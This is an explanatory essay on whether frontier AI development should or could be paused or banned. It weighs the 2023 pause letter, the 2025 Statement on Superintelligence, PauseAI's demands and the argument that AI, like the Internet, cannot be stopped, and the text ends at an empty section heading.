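# Should AI development be stopped or banned? The Internet analogy and the case for a pause

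## What stopping, banning, pausing or slowing AI would mean

The debate over stopping artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether governments or companies should halt, forbid or slow the development of the most capable AI systems, and whether they could. It became public in March 2023, when thousands of researchers and executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. By the autumn of 2026, legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the heads of leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace. Many opponents answer that nobody can stop AI, just as nobody could have stopped the Internet.

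People on both sides use "stop", "ban" and "pause" loosely. A six-month halt to the largest training runs is very different from a permanent prohibition on machine learning, and a good argument against one may not apply to the other. Most serious proposals concern a small class of systems, and their effects would depend on how companies build those systems.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write text, produce computer code, analyse images and operate a computer, whereas most earlier AI programs did one job. Building a frontier model requires data, computer chips, algorithms (the mathematical methods by which a model learns from data) and skilled staff. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts,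 building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

AI development happens in stages. In pre-training, developers feed billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound into a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. When the network makes mistakes, a learning algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, which takes less computing power and more human labour. They then build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

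Using a model, called "inference", happens after training. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, chips run the request through the model's finished weights and return an answer. A rule can therefore forbid new training runs and still leave every finished model in use.

That line has blurred a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that since 2025 developers have drawn more of their gains from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before answering, and less from making models larger. They have also made heavy use of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one model this way for about $10,000, not counting its pre-training. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it spreads frontier abilities cheaply. A rule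 that counts only the computing power used in one big training run will not cover some of this progress.

Chips are the input that a government could most easily monitor, because so few firms make the most advanced ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for fabricating them. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company able to build the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, as The Daily Upside's *ASML Inks Advanced EUV Lithography Deals with Chip Titans TSMC, Samsung* confirmed in September 2026. Four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) bought more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging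 in 2025. Epoch AI does not track Chinese designers such as Huawei, so the data are less complete for China.

Ownership of the finished chips is more scattered. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI computing power at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably accounted for less than half. An authority that wanted to limit what people do with existing chips would therefore have to look in many more places than one limiting new chips, which come from a handful of factories.

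### Ban, moratorium, pause, pacing

A ban is a legal prohibition with no planned end. A pause halts a stated kind of AI development for a set time or until a stated condition is met. A pause is called a moratorium if an authority imposes it or the parties formally agree to it. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. The plan that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in 2026 is mainly a form of pacing.

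Newspapers and campaigners rarely keep to these distinctions. Fortune's (2023) report on the 2023 letter used "pause" in a photo caption, "moratorium" in the opening sentence and "ban" in the web address. In a 2023 debate, specialists who all thought AI was dangerous could not agree on what they meant by "pause", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. They came closer to agreeing on what a successful pause would require. Governments would forbid models trained with more computing power than, say, GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023), leave smaller models alone or put them under a licensing agency, and enforce the rule by monitoring high-performance chips.

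It is more useful to ask what a proposal would stop, who would have to stop, for how long, and what would end the halt. The word "moratorium" doesn't answer these questions. For example, some US politicians have sought a moratorium on state AI laws, which would have halted regulation rather than AI development.

The reach of a halt depends greatly on what is halted. A halt to all AI would cover spam filters and cancer-screening software, and no major proposal goes that far. A halt to large training runs would affect a few dozen developers at most. A halt to superintelligence, the aim of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act now before the US Congress, would apply to something that does not yet exist. Other proposals would stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build better AI models, which then build still better ones. That would affect the daily work of AI laboratories,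 whatever the size of their training runs. A halt to new data centres would limit both training and ordinary use, since both run on the same kind of chips.

### Three proposals

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk. In October 2025 the institute published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has since drawn more than 71,000 signatures. The third proposal comes from PauseAI, a protest movement that the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023. The movement is small, and *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building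 it* puts its spending at under $600,000 over three years, across more than 15 countries. PauseAI (2024) sets out the movement's demands clause by clause, and they are the most detailed of the three proposals.

| | 2023 letter (Future of Life Institute) | 2025 Statement (Future of Life Institute) | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4; release of models with dangerous capabilities |
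| Who stops | All AI labs, with governments to step in if the labs do not act quickly | Not stated | Developers everywhere, under a treaty among all UN members; single countries can start alone |
| For how long | At least six months | No fixed term | No fixed term, possibly for ever |
| What ends it | The passage of time; labs and outside experts write safety protocols meanwhile | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Guaranteed safety and democratic control |

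The 2023 letter is the only one with a time limit, and its six months were too short for the work it called for. Its signatories wanted labs and outside experts to agree on audited safety protocols, and governments to build new regulators, liability rules and tracking of large pools of computing power. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that all this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and described the pause as a way to channel political will. The signatories also did not say what should happen if the protocols were unfinished after six months.

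No leading lab took up the request. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, wrote that six months later companies and consumers had "only accelerated their adoption". *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), the organisers' own assessment after a year, reported that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up, with vast new investments in infrastructure. Governments did more. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and the European Parliament passed the EU AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, because the EU had been working on its law since 2021. The episode is good evidence that competing companies will not stop just because they are asked, but weak evidence about a legally binding moratorium, since no government tried one.

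The letter also did not put a number on "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a workable proxy. PauseAI's limit would cover any general model that has more than 10^12 parameters (roughly, weights), that was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or that its developers expect to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so PauseAI's compute limit is stricter than the letter's phrase, at about half of what GPT-4 used.

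Many models have crossed that line since. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. The developers included ByteDance in China, Mistral in France and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The largest model with a numerical estimate, xAI's Grok-3, had used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4. A halt at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have stopped developers from going beyond the most advanced models of the time. The same limit today would bar them from training new models of a kind that many of them already sell. A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with the growing number or keep raising the threshold.

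The Statement on Superintelligence has no numerical threshold that could become outdated. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar, with "most" in place of "essentially all". A developer starting a training run cannot tell from either definition whether the result will qualify. The effect of the prohibition therefore depends largely on what "development" covers. Many leading companies openly aim to build superintelligence within a decade, as the preamble notes. If "development" includes the steps they are taking now, the prohibition would halt frontier training at once. If it includes only the final system, nothing would stop until a developer was about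 to build that system, and the developer might not know they were about to do so.

### Hard cases

The limit on new training proposed in the 2023 letter would not take away the chatbots that people already use, since the Future of Life Institute wrote that the pause implied no ban on systems already on the market. PauseAI's *FAQ* also says that almost all existing AI would stay legal. This is plausible as a count of AI systems, because very few are anywhere near the frontier, but those few include the most popular chatbots. PauseAI also wants models kept off the market unless tests find no dangerous capabilities, and a strict regulator could apply that test to models already on sale.

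Companies keep chatbots current partly by further fine-tuning, so if a rule treated fine-tuning as new training, existing products would keep running but gradually become outdated. Once a developer releases the trained parameters of an open-weight model, anyone can download and run them, and nobody could recall those copies under either rule.

Delaying a product's release does not by itself pause development. If a company finishes training a model and keeps it from customers for six months, its engineers may spend those months using the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. The delay could even free chips for more development. Outsiders can seldom check whether this is happening, because they know little about the systems that AI companies use only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A waiting period during which a company may not use a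 newly trained model to improve later ones does count as a pause, though a narrow one, because it halts a stated kind of development.

Whether a company intends to pause also matters. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He said this to correct an early draft of the open letter, not to agree to it. A rival or a regulator could not rely on such a gap in a company's schedule as a pause, because the company can end it whenever it likes.

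Some proposed pauses have no agreed end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thought the 2023 letter too weak and called for an indefinite halt. For a developer, an indefinite pause with no exit condition has the same effect as a ban. Adding a condition changes that only if someone can meet it and someone else can certify that they have. PauseAI accepts that alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, may prove unsolvable, and says that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems".

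Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the 2025 Statement as a call for a ban. Russell, who signed it, rejected that word. In a quotation that Hardin published, he called the Statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since we don't call a new drug banned just because its maker has yet to prove it safe. But a drug company knows which agency to apply to and what trials to run, while the Statement doesn't specify who would judge scientific consensus or how public support would be measured. PauseAI, which does call its own demand a "ban", addresses this better by proposing an international agency that could approve individual training runs, and so lift the halt one model at a time.

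## The argument that AI, like the Internet, cannot and should not be stopped

Many opponents of a halt compare AI to the Internet. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the US Senate's commerce committee, said during a round of AI summits that "AI is coming whether you like it or not", and that the question was which nation would win the race. In the same remarks, collected in the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he called AI "even more transformative than the internet" and praised President Bill Clinton for regulating the early Internet lightly. In *Don’t Shut Down AI Development*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2023) argued similarly against the 2023 pause letter. He found the concerns in it "not so different from complaints one might make about the internet itself" and called efforts to stop progress futile. He also quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had written of human-level AI that it was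 not "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever".

None of them sets out the whole argument, but it is easy to reconstruct:

1. Nobody could have stopped the Internet.
2. Stopping it would have been a mistake.
3. AI resembles the Internet in the respects that matter.

If all three premises hold, then probably nobody can stop AI and nobody should.

The claim that AI cannot be stopped is in tension with the claim that it should not be. Cruz says that European regulation "killed the tech industry" there. A government able to do that can stop a technology within its own borders, so "cannot" has to mean that no government can stop AI everywhere. That is a claim about rivalry between states, and its truth does not depend on the history of the Internet.

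### Could anyone have stopped the Internet?

Governments that dislike a network have tried to prevent its invention, limit its spread or control what people do with it. These three approaches have had very different results.

The Internet began as a government project. The US Defense Department's research agency paid for ARPANET, which linked its first two computers, in Los Angeles and Menlo Park, in October 1969. From 1986 the National Science Foundation ran NSFNET, a network for universities and supercomputer centres that became the backbone of the American Internet. Its rules allowed research and education but barred most commercial traffic. Congress relaxed them in 1992, and the foundation closed the backbone in 1995 and left the traffic to private carriers. Officials could have slowed the network's growth at several points by refusing to fund it or leaving the rules as they were.

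The Internet probably could not have been held back for long. In the 1960s, Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently worked out packet switching, which cuts messages into blocks that travel separately. French engineers built their own packet network, Cyclades, in the 1970s. By 1991, American commercial carriers were exchanging traffic without using NSFNET. Some wide network would very likely have appeared without ARPANET, perhaps later and perhaps in a more closed form, like Minitel, which the French state telephone company ran.

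Sam Altman told senators in May 2025, "I do not think the Internet could have happened anywhere else" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). If he is right, a few decisions in Washington could have prevented the Internet. He probably exaggerates, given British and French work on computer networks. But anyone who credits American policy with creating the Internet cannot also call it inevitable.

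The Soviet Union failed to build a national computer network. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, proposed one, later known as OGAS, to manage the planned economy. Thousands of local computing centres would report to regional centres, which would report to a hub in Moscow. In 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full plan after the finance minister opposed it, and the ministries built separate systems that could not exchange data. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames rivalry among these ministries more than any lack of technical skill. In his account, the Americans succeeded through public funding and cooperation, while Soviet officials competed like private firms.

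OGAS shows that institutions can keep a technically feasible network from being built, even without meaning to. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have stopped the Internet. Glushkov wanted a tool for economic planning rather than an open network for the public, and Soviet computer scientists connected to networks abroad in 1990 anyway. Because OGAS failed, the country lost about two decades of development, while other countries continued theirs.

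A technology's spread is much harder to stop once it consists of software that anyone can run. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), by a group of Internet policy scholars who oppose a pause, describes how the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and tried for decades to keep strong encryption from civilians. The effort failed. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad over the Internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of its export rules. Web browsers now use encryption that the government once treated as a weapon. This is the best Internet-era precedent for the view that AI cannot be stopped, but PGP was a small program that one person could write and any home computer could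 run.

The physical network is easier to stop, at least for a while. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 deliberate Internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. The count includes regional cuts and blocks on single platforms, and few of the shutdowns were as broad as Egypt's in January 2011, when the government took nearly the whole country offline for about five days. Governments can do this because most traffic passes through a few licensed carriers, which obey orders. But banks and businesses need the network, so governments rarely keep it off for long. Egypt's protests continued despite the shutdown, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned in February.

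China went further by controlling how people used the Internet while allowing the network to grow. In March 2000 Clinton joked that its attempts to crack down on the Internet were like "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". Chinese authorities have since blocked Google, Facebook and Wikipedia and made domestic platforms remove forbidden posts. The country now has more than a billion Internet users. Determined people get round the filters, but most do not try, so an imperfect control can still change what most people do. When the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools for reaching blocked sites, access alone had little effect on whether they read censored news.

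The claim that nobody could have stopped the Internet is mostly right about its spread around the world, once the designs were public and the equipment was cheap. It is doubtful about the network's invention at a particular time and place. It is wrong about the Internet's use, as China's censorship shows. That censorship is nothing to admire, and whether a technology can be controlled is a separate question from whether it should be.

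### Was it right to leave the Internet alone?

Hardly anyone now thinks governments should have stopped the Internet, but people still disagree about how much governments should have regulated it. Those who cite the 1990s in this debate have a specific policy in mind. In 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. Lawfare quotes two of its principles: "The private sector should lead" and "Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce." A year earlier Congress had passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

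*Adam Thierer Testimony*, delivered to a House subcommittee in 2025, argued that America had benefited because the Internet was "born free" of heavy regulation. Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cited official estimates that the US digital economy produced over $4 trillion of gross output in 2022 and supported 8.9 million jobs. These figures measure the size of the industry but do not show how much of it depended on light regulation.

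Cruz tries to answer that by comparing the American and European economies. He told the hearing that Altman attended that the two were almost the same size in 1993, and that the American economy is now more than 50% larger, thanks to technology and shale gas. Europe is weak in technology, but the figure is a poor measure of what regulation did, because it depends on exchange rates and the EU's membership has changed greatly since 1993. Adjusted for local prices, the two economies are still close in total size. Europe also did not take the "prior approval" approach to the early Internet that Cruz describes. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 forbade member states to require prior authorisation for online services, and it gave hosting companies a conditional liability shield of their own. Europe's stricter digital laws mostly came later, when American companies were already dominant. Fragmented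 markets and scarcer venture capital explain Europe's weakness at least as plausibly as regulation does.

American policy was also less hands-off than its admirers remember. The 1996 law that contained Section 230 also made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, and that rule ended only because the Supreme Court struck it down in 1997. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting the online privacy of children under 13.

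People have since blamed the permissive parts of this policy for harms. Courts held that Section 230 protected Backpage, a classified-advertising site, against lawsuits by victims of sex trafficking. Congress did not change the law until 2018, 22 years after passing it. Cruz himself wants more regulation of some online services. When he praised Clinton's light touch, he also promoted the Take It Down Act, a federal law that makes platforms remove sexual deepfakes at a victim's request, and his bill to keep children under 13 off social media. He said platforms push "so much garbage" to children.

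This history supports letting a promising technology grow, but not leaving it without rules. Even the case for growth relies on hindsight. We know that the Internet's mistakes were survivable because we have survived them, and nobody can yet say the same about AI systems that do not exist.

### From Internet taxes to state AI laws

The clearest use of 1990s policy as a model for AI came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. Their precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016), the act barred states and cities for three years from taxing Internet access or imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online trade. States that already taxed access could continue. Congress kept renewing the moratorium and made it permanent in 2016.

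Thierer proposed an AI version in a 2024 paper that drew on this act, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. He wanted a "learning period" in which states could not add new rules for AI. He told Congress that a start-up founder in a dorm room might otherwise face hundreds of different definitions and compliance duties. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025. He believed consumers would still be protected because laws on fraud, defective products and civil rights already cover AI.

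In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI regulation to their large budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation" governing AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years (Hung, 2026). This was far broader than the 1998 Internet Tax Freedom Act on which it was modeled. That act stopped certain taxes, and state courts have read even those limits narrowly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021). The AI proposal would have suspended safety rules for a whole technology without a federal law to replace them. Cruz told his May 2025 hearing that the tax moratorium had been a "10-year" one, which made the two look more alike than they were. The tax moratorium began as a three-year measure and became permanent, which raised the concern that an AI moratorium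 could also be extended.

The Dispatch reported that 17 Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general opposed the plan. The Senate version tied a shorter, five-year moratorium to federal money for broadband. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were again trying to block state AI laws by November. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband funds. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides parts of state laws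 such as Colorado's AI Act. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that neither a president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

States have mostly continued to legislate. By June 2026 they were "increasingly" regulating AI despite the president's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on giving notice while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original, before any court had ruled.

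Proposals in Congress have narrowed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers only for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, which would make the federal rule a minimum. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a broad bar on state laws less likely.

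A Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The effort to pre-empt the states began as an imitation of the light regulation of the 1990s. At least one version now includes a federal power to stop a product, while the 1997 framework included no such power over websites.

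### Where AI resembles the Internet and where it does not

Whether AI resembles the Internet depends on which part of AI one means. People use and copy finished models much as they do other software, but training a frontier model is a large industrial project.

| | The Internet | Using and copying finished AI models | Training frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of builders | Thousands of networks, millions of websites | Anyone who can download a model or rent access | A few dozen developers at most |
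| Cost of entry | A computer and a monthly subscription | Nothing, or a monthly subscription | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Physical bottlenecks | Cables and licensed carriers in each country | Data centres for large models, almost none for small ones | Advanced chips from a handful of factories |
| Ease of copying | Easy, since the protocols are public | Easy once a developer publishes the weights | Hard without the chips, staff and unpublished methods |
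| Speed of change | About 25 years from first link to mass use | 500 million weekly ChatGPT users within two and a half years | About 22 times more computing power from GPT-4 (2023) to Grok-3 (2025) |
| Worst plausible failure | Crime, surveillance, long outages | Fraud, cyberattacks and other misuse on a large scale | Disputed; some researchers fear loss of human control |
| Chance to correct mistakes | Good, though often decades late | Good for hosted models, poor for published weights | Good if failures start small, perhaps none if they do not |

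The comparison works best for the AI that people already have. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don’t work 100%* (January 2026) suggests that if all work on improving models stopped, existing ones would still transform the world over a period of years, "as smartphones and the internet did". That seems right, since businesses would keep finding uses for the models they already had. Governments trying to suppress these uses would face the same difficulties they had with encryption.

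Even here the likeness is incomplete, because companies keep many of the best models on their own servers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, which were among the world's most advanced, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. No single order could have done that to the World Wide Web. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* treats the episode as evidence that stopping AI does not work, since Anthropic noted that the vulnerability behind the order could be reproduced in rival systems. "Knowledge, once spread, cannot be uninvented," the essay continues. The episode supports the narrower conclusion that an order to one company does not remove an ability its competitors share.

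The comparison with the Internet mostly fails for frontier training, which needs scarce chips that a new website does not. Supporters of a ban use this difference to argue that AI can be stopped. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that few people own the hardware for advanced AI. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* goes further and claims that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough to pause the most advanced models. This is too optimistic, because developers in China, France and Saudi Arabia have already passed PauseAI's own compute limit. A California ban would stop some of the leading companies, but the pause would last only until they moved or others caught up.

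Scholars at the Internet Governance Project write that a moratorium would need the consent of "every government and every firm in the computer industry", and that enforcing it would mean "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. That might be true of a halt to all AI research, but a halt to the largest training runs would involve only a small part of the industry. Their objection that no one could force a large, unwilling state to comply is much stronger, but it applies to any arms agreement and depends little on the Internet analogy.

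Goertzel's version has a different weakness. He compared the threat from language models to the threat from Reddit or TikTok because he thought such models were incapable of real invention or long chains of original reasoning. Those limits were already in dispute in 2023, and models have since gone well beyond them. He opposed a pause because he thought AI was not dangerous enough to justify one, not because he thought technology in general was unstoppable. He accepted that bans are the right response to "bioweapons and suitcase nukes". He also wanted AI to become decentralised like the Internet, which he thought no company or government controlled. This implies that AI was not yet like the Internet in that respect.

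AI may become more like the Internet over time. As methods improve and chips get cheaper, developers need less money and hardware to reach a given level of ability, so more of them can do it. A halt that today involves a few dozen companies might involve thousands in ten years. The claim that nobody can stop AI would then be closer to the truth, at least for models with today's abilities. This gives people who want a halt a reason to hurry, but it also gives their opponents a reason to doubt that any halt could last.

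The argument against stopping AI depends partly on the speed of change. Legislators took decades to address some of the Internet's harms, and society withstood the delay because those harms, though serious, left it able to respond. If AI's failures are similar, governments can reasonably follow the approach of the 1990s, letting companies build first and writing rules as problems appear. But that policy could be disastrous if some failures would be sudden or permanent, and we cannot infer from the Internet's history which kind to expect.

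Even at its strongest, the Internet analogy applies only to finished models. Once a capable model is public and cheap to run, governments will probably have no more success abolishing it than they had with strong encryption. They might still restrict its use, as China restricts use of the Internet, though imperfectly and with some loss of freedom. This is a good argument against trying to take chatbots away from the public or recall published weights, but few supporters of a pause propose either. It gives little reason to doubt that governments could refuse permission for a training run that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips.

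## Whether technologies that can be built always get built

A government that could block a large training run might still doubt that doing so is worthwhile if it believes somebody will build superintelligence anyway. That doubt draws on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it more than they steer it.

People who call advanced AI "inevitable" may mean that someone will build it eventually, that someone will build it soon whatever anyone does, or that no single company or country can prevent it by holding back. Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive by the year 2500, a twenty-year pause would still be possible. Restraint by all companies together might also change a great deal, even if restraint by any one of them changed nothing.

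### Eventually

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a careful version of the long-run claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. A basic capability is something like flight, rather than a particular aircraft. Bostrom reasoned that progress elsewhere keeps making a neglected line of research easier, until even a tiny effort is enough.

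He names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop something they could have developed, even though other research continued. A lasting ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail would assume the point in dispute.

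The condition that research does not cease applies to science as a whole. If governments stopped only AI research, chip-making, neuroscience and mathematics would continue, and by Bostrom's reasoning they would make superintelligence steadily easier to build. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban, which would have to hold against ever easier methods. It is much less of a problem for a pause, because Bostrom sets no date and accepts that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others. He also points out that having a capability does not mean using it.

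The best evidence for the long-run claim is that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made at about the same time. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley concludes from such surveys that almost all significant new technologies have two or more independent inventors.

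In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, checked this against a broader list of about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one inventor produced a workable description or made a serious attempt. In 72 cases, more than one inventor succeeded or came close.

In ordinary research, far fewer people are ready to make a discovery if the first team drops it. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, puts the chance that another team is about to publish the same result at roughly 2% to 3% for a typical scientific paper. If that chance stayed the same every year, an idea that its author dropped would more likely than not still be unpublished twenty years later. Important ideas attract more people. If the chance were 10% each year, only 12% of dropped ideas would still be unpublished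 after two decades. Superintelligence is clearly one of the important ideas, since many wealthy companies are pursuing it at once.

But Potter's list contains only things that somebody invented, so it could not include a technology that everyone declined to build. The inventors on it were also free to try. If Bell had given up, Gray would have invented the telephone, but a law against telephones would have stopped them both. Independent invention is therefore strong evidence that no single inventor is necessary, but weak evidence about the effect of an obstacle that all inventors face at the same time.

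It also leaves open which version of a technology people will end up with. Clancy's outline *Are technologies inevitable* notes that ideas can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and that a design with an early lead tends to keep it, often for accidental reasons. There may be only a few useful designs, in which case inventors would converge on them anyway. But if there are many, some kind of superintelligence could be inevitable even if building one with today's methods is not.

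### Soon, whatever anyone does

People have often taken a long time to develop useful inventions. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) uses penicillin to argue that economic forces drive technology less strongly than people assume.

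The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives older examples of delayed technologies in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In AI, early funding and hardware favoured programs that followed hand-written rules, which may have delayed neural networks by decades.

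The better argument for expecting AI soon is that nobody is neglecting it now. Researchers also keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needed 100 times the compute allowed by law, developers could train an equally able one within the limit after about four years at the low estimate, or little more than one year at the high estimate.

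This arithmetic assumes that research continues at full speed under the limit, which is doubtful because researchers test many of their ideas on large training runs. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants AI development halted, concludes that governments would also have to restrict some research to get more than a few months of restraint. That is a lot to ask, but it means the date depends on what governments and researchers do, contrary to the claim that AI is coming soon regardless.

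Grace argues more broadly that people often slow technologies deliberately. She lists technologies she considers valuable that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She writes that the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have often been similarly cautious without signing an agreement. She also objects to treating a delay that cannot last for ever as no delay at all.

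Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. American regulators slow down medicines, housing and nuclear power, and every state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam. They think most of this regulation is excessive, and that the drug regulator causes more deaths than it prevents, but they also think it shows that governments are good at impeding things. Their examples are mostly domestic, though, and rules like hairdresser licensing don't give foreign powers a military advantage.

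Maas looked for cases with higher stakes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. States have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas suspects lists of abandoned technologies are too short, because unbuilt technologies leave few records and people later assume they could never have worked.

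Some abandoned technologies could not be built, or did not work well enough. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding and had to compete with missiles. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but petrol cars also went further between stops. He concedes that motives are hard to disentangle, and that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier with other technologies. Those technologies often took a long time to develop, with uncertain results and nothing to sell along the way, and were often controlled by a single institution that could cancel the project.

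### "If we don't, someone else will"

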